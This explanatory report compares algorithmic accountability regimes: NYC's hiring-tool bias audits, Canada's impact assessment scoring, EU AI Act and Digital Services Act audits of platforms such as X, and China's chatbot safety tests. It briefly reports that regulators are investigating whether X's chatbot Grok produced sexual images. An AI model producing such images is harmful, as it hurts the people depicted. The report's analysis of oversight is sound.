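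Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. One called it "the first pancake", which comes out badly but has to be made before the others. No earlier law had required companies to measure bias in commercial hiring software and publish the result. The 116 audits are flawed, but researchers can now compare them, and much of what is known about the flaws comes from the audits being public.

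The law may also have done some good inside companies. Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to bring change by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told them it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. An auditor told Groves and colleagues the process had made clients write down how their systems worked and given staff terms for discussing them.

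This is a fair defence of passing the law in 2021, but a weaker one of leaving it unchanged. The evidence of better habits comes from a few accounts by employers and by auditors who sell the service. An employer that drops its software may go back to recruiters who are more biased than the software was. Because employers can in effect choose whether to be measured, a rise in the average published ratio could reflect fairer tools or just more selective publishing.

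Two changes would help without requiring any new statistics. Wright and colleagues recommend covering every tool that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and creating a common repository for audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would post it so that nobody could quietly replace last year's results. With both changes, a missing audit would usually indicate a violation, and DCWP could find many violations by comparing a list of employers that use such tools with a list of those that have filed audits.

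### What changed in 2026

DCWP now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who took over around the start of the year and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use before DCWP asks. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws.

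This removes much of the old excuse about resources. Levine could also reverse DCWP's decision, made before he arrived, to look for violations only after receiving complaints. But he has many other targets, including hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and personalised prices. Fines under Local Law 144, or a sharp rise in published audits, would be better evidence of change than a bigger budget.

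The New York City Council has not fixed the audit requirement. Its *Local Law No. 25* (2026) instead requires a study of how automated tools affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees.

### What other states copied

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Unlike New York City's law, they do not require an audit. Illinois is stricter in one respect, because New York City's law does not itself prohibit a bad audit result. But an Illinois employer can avoid learning its own impact ratio, and an applicant who suspects discrimination has no published figure to start from.

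Since December 19, 2025, New York State has also required local governments, school districts and public universities to disclose on their websites any tools that automate or replace human employment decisions, according to *Legislative Victory* (2026), a summary by the public employees' union CSEA. Applicants can at least learn from these disclosures that a tool exists.

California gives employers a reason to test for bias without requiring them to. Civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 make an employer's bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, along with the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results. An employer that tested carefully and fixed the problems it found has a better defence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers that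 screen candidates with AI.

New Jersey came closer to copying the audit. A 2022 bill would have barred vendors from selling a hiring tool without a recent bias audit, putting the duty on the companies that hold much of the data, but it did not pass. In December 2025, the state's civil rights agency adopted rules that apply the law on unequal results to automated hiring tools but do not require audits.

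Colorado's rules on biased algorithms in insurance, in effect since November 2023, do not require an independent audit, as Groves and colleagues note. The state's broader AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered hiring among other important decisions. As signed in 2024, it required no independent audit, but most deployers had to complete an impact assessment, which they could write themselves. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

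## What must an impact assessment contain, and who writes it?

Colorado's plan to let deployers write their own impact assessments followed common practice. In Canada, the European Union and the United States, the organisation that wants to use the system nearly always writes the assessment. An outsider may check it later, but in Canada this happens only if the organisation's own answers indicate a high enough risk.

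### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in effect since 2019, requires a federal department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make, or help make, an official decision about a member of the public. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the government's central management office.

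The assessment is an online form. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department is doing to reduce the risk), worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026. Questions about data carry 55 of the risk points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's effects. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. In the directive's 2023 text, a higher level brought heavier duties:

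| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may make it | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | Head of the department |
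| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

The 15% deduction can change a system's duties. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers the score to 45%, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to make the final decision. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction.

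The form also requires officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may rate it as safer than one that has investigated. A more cautious form would give unknown answers the highest score.

Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they publish the final version. They must also update it when they change what the system does.

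### Scoring a benefits tool

One published example comes from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The department pays employment insurance, and its staff may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. About 300,000 such recalculations arise each year. To reduce the backlog on old claims, the department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department could then close the cases with a predicted "no change" and give its staff the rest.

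The department used an earlier version of the form, for which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. Its risk points came from these answers:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system assists an officer rather than replacing one | 2 |
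| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Little or no impact on rights, equality, health, economic interests or the environment | 5 |
| The system uses personal information in decisions about the same people | 6 |
| It draws on several data sources and connects to other IT systems | 8 |
| Who controls and collected the data, and its security classification | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The tool scored 30 out of 126 points, or 24%, which made it Level I. The department earned 63% of the mitigation points, too few for the deduction, but the tool was Level I without it. At that level, the department had no duty to get an expert review or to notify claimants.

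Three more points would have put the tool in Level II. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), in which Canada's immigration department assessed two tools for work permits, shows how easily a single answer can add that many. IRCC answered "yes" when asked whether the project was under intense public scrutiny, which added three points, and whether the stakes were very high, which added four. The benefits department answered "no" to both. It also answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable, although many of them had presumably lost their jobs.

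Some of the benefits department's other answers are hard to accept. It reported that the model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy and that the worst error would be to class someone entitled to a higher benefit as "no change", yet it rated the effect on claimants' economic interests as "little to no impact". It denied that the algorithm would be hard to explain, but said in the mitigation section that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. It justified its rating for people's rights with a paragraph about reducing the backlog, and gave the same paragraph in answer to five other questions.

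The tool may still be fairly harmless. Staff spot-check the closed cases at random, and an officer redoes the calculation if a claimant inquires. But a claimant who has received no notice is unlikely to know there is anything to inquire about.

### Who checks the answers

From Level II upwards, an expert outside the project must review the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to begin by checking the department's answers and confirming the level. That is a sensible first step, but a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids peer review altogether, so no reviewer will catch the error.

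The department also chooses the reviewer, who may be a public servant from elsewhere, an academic, a researcher from a campaign group or a commercial vendor. It may pay for the work, but the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer must disclose. Reviewers examine the system's documents and, where possible, the model, but need not reproduce its results. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The guide also encourages the department to publish a response, which would show whether it followed the advice.

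IRCC's work-permit tools scored 52 points out of 126, or 41%, and so needed a review. A reviewer could ask why IRCC answered "no" to whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", an answer that added no points. IRCC explained elsewhere that it might not disclose the tools' rules to the public, to protect the immigration system. It may have thought the question covered only commercial secrets, but applicants still might not be able to see the rules.

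### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, without points or levels, from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The duty applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, and exempts those that run critical infrastructure. A public hospital that bought hiring software would therefore have to write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that bought the same software would not.

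Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how staff will oversee the system; and
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including who will be responsible and how people can complain.

The deployer must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. The deployer does not have to publish the full assessment, although deployers that are public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database. The public cannot see database entries on policing or migration. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups in the assessment, but Article 27 does not require it.

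These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amendment that also postponed developers' duties for high-risk systems, moved the starting date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, warns that systems already on the market by the new date may escape the Act's high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

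The Omnibus also lets a deployer reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi, which opposed the Omnibus, accepts that this could avoid duplication but worries that deployers will claim the privacy assessment covers everything and skip the rest. It argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in these assessments, whereas a system can harm people's rights through its design or through automation itself. For example, a hospital could keep every CV secure while its hiring tool wrongly rejected nurses who had trained abroad. Much will depend on the template that the EU's AI Office must provide, which EDRi was still awaiting in June 2026.

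### US agencies and New York City's inventory

US federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. An official must sign to accept the risk, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements.

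New York City asks less of its agencies. Local Law 35 of 2021 requires them to report each year on any tool that uses AI or similar data analysis, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. For 2025, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. Of the 58 participating agencies, 19 reported these tools and the other 39, including the Housing Authority, the Department of Finance and DCWP, reported none.

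Some entries are informative. The city's child welfare agency uses a model to predict which children under investigation are most likely to suffer severe harm. A quality assurance team has time to review about 3,000 of the roughly 50,000 investigations each year, so it reviews those with the highest predicted risk. The entry describes the data behind the model and explains that the agency does not show investigators the scores. But it gives no error rate and no comparison by race, which a family under investigation might reasonably want to see. The inventory lists the tools and roughly describes what they do, but it does not assess their impact.

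It probably also misses some tools. At a 2024 City Council hearing, a city technology official said that agencies certify their own reports and that the technology office cannot independently verify them all (summarised in citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024).

The State Comptroller reached a similar view in a follow-up audit published on August 27, 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit, and as of April it was still developing its process for assessing AI risks. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), the comptroller found the inventory incomplete and criticised the city for relying on voluntary risk assessments and on what agencies chose to report. The city replied that its latest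 inventory contained a record number of tools, which is progress but does not show how many are still missing.

New legislation could move some of this work away from the agencies that want the tools. It requires the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City & State reported after the audit that City Hall had budgeted six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

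### How good are the assessments?

Canada offers the best evidence, because its departments must publish their assessments. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, a World Privacy Forum report, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published assessments more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half were on immigration systems. As with New York's bias audits, one cannot tell from the count how many departments failed to publish. Kaye found that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that quality improved when government departments used teams with mixed expertise.

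The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges and risks. In 2023 the Secretariat proposed requiring departments to finish peer reviews before launching a system and to publish at least a summary. The directive now requires both. A review finished after launch can still lead to repairs, but people have already been subject to the system's decisions.

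The levels are a limited guide to a tool's risk. In *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament, the immigration department (IRCC) listed seven published assessments of tools for visitors, spouses, refugees and others, all rated Level II. The tools may have been similar in risk. Officials may also have designed them, or answered the questions, to stay below Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the head of the department must approve the system. IRCC reported a perfect score for compliance with the directive, which is consistent with either explanation.

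Kaye also warns that people can misread the scores. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* says an impact assessment "concluded that the tool has little to no impact on Canadians". "Little to no impact" is the form's standard label for Level I, the category produced by officials' own answers. A reader could easily mistake it for the finding of an independent study.

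Consultation with affected people looks weak, although a few published forms cannot show how common the problem is. For the benefits tool, the department consulted its own lawyers, privacy office and policy staff, but nobody outside government. A group representing unemployed workers might have questioned the claim that a wrongly closed case would have little economic impact. In the older form, consulting outsiders earned one of the 46 points available for mitigation. The current form is better, with four questions on consultation instead of two, but departments can still leave affected people out.

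### Why let organisations assess themselves?

Officials who assess their own system can start while its design is still easy to change. They can drop a questionable source of data, or decide that the software should never refuse anyone. New York's bias audit, by contrast, usually comes after an employer has bought the tool and rejected people with it. Officials also know more than an outsider about what their organisation wants and what it could do instead.

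IRCC's work-permit tools show how much an early choice of this kind can matter. They can find that an applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. This prevents automated refusals, however badly the tools perform, whereas an outside audit could only discover wrongful refusals afterwards. IRCC may well have chosen this limit for legal or political reasons before anyone started the questionnaire, but an impact assessment is supposed to prompt such decisions, and an auditor who arrives after launch cannot make them.

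Canada's guide tells departments to start peer review early enough to fix problems but late enough for the reviewer to have a real system to examine. The department's own staff can work on the assessment throughout the project, which is a good reason for them to write it but doesn't justify letting their score decide whether anyone else reviews the system. Canada could keep the early assessment and send a random sample of Level I systems to peer reviewers, which would give departments a reason to answer carefully without delaying most projects.

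## What have yearly audits of large online platforms found?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their own risks and to pay an outside firm to audit them every year. The platforms have published two rounds of audits and part of a third. In the first two rounds, nearly every platform received a "negative" overall opinion, though this is usually less serious than it sounds. Several auditors gave no opinion on the duties most closely tied to public harm because the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, was already investigating.

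### From risk report to publication

Platforms and search engines must hire an auditor if at least 10% of the EU's population visits them each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission's list includes services from Meta, Google, TikTok and Booking.com. In August 2026, the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it listed as a search engine.

Each year's cycle runs as follows:

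1. The company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service (Article 34). These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks (Article 35).
3. It hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with Articles 34 and 35 and with dozens of narrower duties, such as telling users why it removed their posts (Article 37).
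4. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty and on the company's compliance overall. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable.
5. The company writes an implementation report, in which it either adopts the recommendations or explains why it won't.
6. It publishes all these reports within three months of receiving the audit, with confidential material redacted.

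The auditor cannot force the company to change anything. The Commission can, and it can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. (It charges the platforms a yearly supervisory fee too, separate from what they pay their auditors.)

The Act has three main rules to keep auditors independent. A firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Its fee may not depend on the result. None of these rules stops a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

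### The opinions so far

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). Only two of the 19 platforms, AliExpress and X, changed auditors for the second round.

In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms, all but Wikipedia, received a negative overall opinion. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 of 21 platforms received a negative opinion in the second round, a year later. Snapchat received "positive with comments", and the only fully positive opinion went to Stripchat, a pornography site that the Commission has since removed from its list. Two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not yet published their audits.

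Failing a single duty makes a platform's overall opinion negative, so that opinion is a poor guide to how well the platform did. Opinions on individual duties were much more positive. KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. A platform that failed 6% of 75 duties would have four or five failures, but it would get the same overall opinion as one that failed all 75. Duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions in the second round.

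KPMG carried out some of the audits, so it is not a neutral judge of this trend. The labels are also inconsistent. In its 2025 audit of Google Play (Google, 2025), EY used "negative – except for" for partial compliance, even when Google had fixed the fault during the period under review. Some of the improvement may also have come from auditors withholding opinions on duties that a platform might have failed.

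### Two audits of X

Audits of the social network X, formerly Twitter, show how much can depend on the choice of auditor. The consultancy FTI Consulting carried out the first one from March to August 2024. Its report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), contains at least eight negative opinions.

FTI found that X relied on users to state their own age, so it could not reliably protect children or keep adverts away from them. X had not fully assessed the risks of each system that chooses what users see, and had no good measure of whether its safeguards worked. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and those posts could add to the risk.

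Some of FTI's milder opinions are as informative as the negative ones. FTI rated X "positive with comments" on the duty to enforce its rules fairly, even though it noticed that accounts with large followings or "verified" status appeared to get different treatment. A reader who looked only at the ratings would miss this fairly serious problem.

FTI lacked the evidence to conclude whether X had met two duties: handling users' reports of illegal content promptly and fairly, and keeping the documents behind its risk assessment. FTI said that X's concerns about commercially or legally privileged information had reduced the evidence FTI could collect in some areas.

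FTI's own report was careless in places. Its table of opinions lists the duty to confirm receipt of a user's report twice, once as negative and once as positive, apparently because someone pasted the wrong text into a row. Its declaration of independence also does not quite address the Act's rule, which applies to the firm. FTI stated that the staff it assigned had not worked on any X matter for at least 12 months.

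X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. According to Albert, X argued that the law was still uncertain and that the Commission, which had been investigating the company since December 2023, might reach a different view. X then hired another firm, BDO.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties and gives positive opinions, with or without comments, on 51 of them. Another 14 concerned situations that had not arisen during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. It declined to judge the remaining ten, which were all under investigation by the Commission. They included the core duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

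BDO explained that the investigation suggested X might be breaking these rules, but that it had not seen enough of the Commission's reasons or benchmarks to design proper tests. It therefore gave a negative overall opinion, although it had found no failures. Without those ten duties, it wrote, the opinion would have been "positive with comments". X's previous auditor had also given a negative overall opinion, after finding several failures.

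BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In the first round, auditors also withheld opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Officially, they did so because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

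The official reason for withholding opinions is not very convincing, because an auditor can give an opinion and state that it is based on the evidence available. FTI did this in 2024, stating that its audit did not prejudge any action by the authorities. Withholding opinions wherever the Commission has opened an investigation also makes the audit least useful for the platforms and duties that worry the regulator most.

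### What the Commission found

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches, which can be set beside the opinions of X's two auditors:

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive users through design | Negative | No opinion | Breach |
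| Keep a usable public archive of adverts | Positive, partly with comments | No opinion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | No opinion | Breach |
| Assess how the service's design affects risks | Negative | No opinion | No decision yet |
| Reduce systemic risks | Negative | No opinion | No decision yet |

Even FTI, the stricter auditor, missed two of the three breaches for which the European Commission fined X. FTI noticed that searching X's archive of adverts could be impractical, but treated this as something to improve. The Commission decided that the archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to examine potential threats. FTI also passed X on researchers' access to data, whereas the Commission found that X's procedures were full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the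 Digital Services Act*.

FTI and the Commission agreed that X had broken the rule on deceptive design, but apparently for different reasons. In its summary, FTI criticised X for having no established process to find manipulative designs. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark that X sold to users because it exposed people to scams by impersonators.

In fairness to FTI, it had about five months to cover the whole Act, while the Commission spent two years on a much narrower case and had legal powers to demand information. FTI published negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks in 2024, and the Commission had still not ruled on this a year later. Such early warnings are a good reason to have yearly audits, provided that the auditor is willing to give them.

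The case of AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace, reflects worse on the auditors. Its first auditor, KPMG, withheld an opinion on how the company assessed and reduced systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in those duties, the largest penalty under the Act up to then. *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings, and had overstated how well its systems detected and removed illegal goods. An auditor with access to the company's staff and records could have looked into both. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect improvements the company had made (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

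None of this gives a reliable error rate for the audits, because the Commission has finished few cases and chose platforms and duties where it already suspected a breach. Nobody has made the same comparison for duties that the auditors passed and the Commission never examined.

### Procedures or harms?

Albert reviewed all 19 audits from the first round and found that, on systemic risk, auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the company had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had paperwork that matched the Act, so a platform could pass these checks while still exposing millions of people to fraud.

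Large platforms must assess major new features before launch. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when an assessment is required, but did not say whether any feature launched that year should have had one.

Auditors differed even on narrower duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on a rule requiring platforms to let influencers declare paid content. All eight passed, but the auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour. FTI rated X "positive with comments" on this rule while noting that X could not detect paid content that users failed to declare.

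Auditors respond that the law gave them no benchmarks. Article 35 requires "effective" measures but does not define how much illegal content, or how much harm to elections or mental health, is too much. According to BDO's report, X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and "developing benchmarks, as needed". BDO also warned that different but acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results. An auditor that set its own limit for harm to elections would be making a political judgement on behalf of a private firm, and the platform would dispute it.

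This answer is fair for some harms, but it works badly for physical products, because the EU already has safety standards for them. When the Commission investigated Temu, another Chinese marketplace, it had an independent organisation buy goods from the site and test them, which an auditor could also have done. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

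Auditors can test for illegal posts, though this is harder than testing chargers. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) discuss methods auditors could use, including sampling content and checking it against the law. For example, an auditor could draw a random sample of posts and have lawyers estimate what share is illegal. The lawyers would disagree about some posts, and the law varies between countries, but even a rough estimate repeated each year could show whether a platform's safeguards were helping.

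The Temu decision also gives auditors a clearer standard for judging risk reports. The Commission objected that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own site, and had not properly assessed how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread illegal goods. Auditors can check a report for both flaws without having to decide how many dangerous products are acceptable.

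It is unclear whether the reports are improving. Writing for a European civil liberties group in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, Arning reports that the group found no relevant progress between the first and second rounds in how platforms handle risks to democracy. In the third round, X acknowledges the danger of AI-generated sexual images but mostly describes them as content made elsewhere (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images. X's report would still satisfy an auditor who checked only whether it mentioned the risk.

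In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on child safety, which give auditors more to judge platforms against. Most of the companies that have published 2026 reports compare their practices with the guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

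## Where must a product pass a safety review before sale?

Some laws require a review before release, unlike the Digital Services Act, whose auditors examine platforms that millions of people already use. China reviews chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public, and the United States reviews medical devices. The EU will require an assessment of "high-risk" AI from December 2027. In all three places the developer does most of the testing, but the rules differ on whether anyone else must check the results. The EU will not require an outside check before sale for most high-risk AI.

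### China's test for chatbots

In China, a company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing through its local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). This presumably covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The filing works much like a licence. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, may take down public services that have not filed.

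The tests come from a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The filing is binding, whereas the standard is formally only a recommended way to show that a service is safe enough. It lists 31 risks and sets these minimums:

| What the tester checks | Questions in the bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
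| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each sample |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data contain no illegal or "unhealthy" material | None | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | 96% and 98% |

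The developer builds the question banks and must update them at least once a month. The 90% mark applies to the model's unfiltered answers, so a developer can't pass by adding a word filter. The standard also suggests training the model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on similar questions. Regulators and outside testing bodies can also use the standard to check a developer's results.

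A model can fail badly on one risk and still pass the test, because the 90% pass mark is an average over very different risks. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on gender discrimination. If it contains exactly 50 among 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave discriminatory answers to all 25 and answered everything else correctly would score 97.5%. A model that failed every question on four such risks could still score about 90%. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but it would require larger samples.

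The same score also covers political control. The standard's first group of risks, headed "content that violates the socialist core values concept", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as breaches of privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A chatbot could lose marks for criticising the government just as it would for encouraging violence, so users can learn little from a pass about either kind of answer. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security".

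The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't avoid the political questions by making its model refuse them all. The model's answers must also stay within the limits.

The list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or for a model escaping human control, both of which are important in testing frontier models elsewhere. Some dangerous answers would count under terrorism or national security, but a developer could meet the minimums without asking the model any questions about viruses.

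Developers that now take the test helped to write it, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped. Such collaboration is normal for a technical standard, and the companies know what is practical, but they also have an interest in pass marks they can reach. The American centre that published the English translation says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

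The filing has not stopped companies from launching services. Cui (2025) reports that the number of registered services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later and more than 490 by July 2025. Another 48 completed the process in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That is about 24 a month, close to the pace of early 2025. These figures leave out services that failed, withdrew or are still waiting, so they don't show how hard the test is to pass.

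Recent Chinese rules add stricter checks for AI companions that imitate people. According to Chambers, those that reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, must now undergo a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, and app stores must verify compliance before listing a service. A product can reach a user threshold only after it is in wide use, so this assessment supplements the filing. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a simpler rule that bans companies from offering virtual companions or relatives to minors. It also notes an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, that provides in general terms for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

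### When an EU developer can certify itself

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use in one of eight areas, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. In seven of the eight areas, including hiring, education and law enforcement, the developer assesses its own system without a notified body (a government-designated assessor, often a private firm), according to the European Commission's *Article 43*.

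In a self-assessment, the developer mainly checks documents. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation and checks its design and development process, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The software company in the earlier hiring example would certify its own tool this way, and no outsider would have to approve the tool before a hospital used it, though a regulator could investigate later.

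The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Developers can certify these systems themselves only if they have fully applied official EU technical standards or, where these are available, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public regulator takes the notified body's place.

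Regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, follow the assessment procedure in their own laws. The 2026 amendment to the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't in itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. A manufacturer can still skip outside assessment if the product's own law allows this for manufacturers that follow official standards, but the standards it follows must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The amendment also moved machinery out of this group, leaving it mainly to machinery law.

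According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, when a notified body is involved, it examines the developer's quality management and technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. It can inspect the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. If the system does not comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the system fails because of its training data, the developer has to retrain it before applying again.

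The developer normally chooses the notified body. The developer must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer. It could still apply first to the one with the most lenient reputation.

If a company builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it, or if the system is part of one of the largest online platforms, the 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the job if the work is poor, but the developer still pays. Since most high-risk uses need no outside assessment, this arrangement will probably apply mainly to biometric systems.

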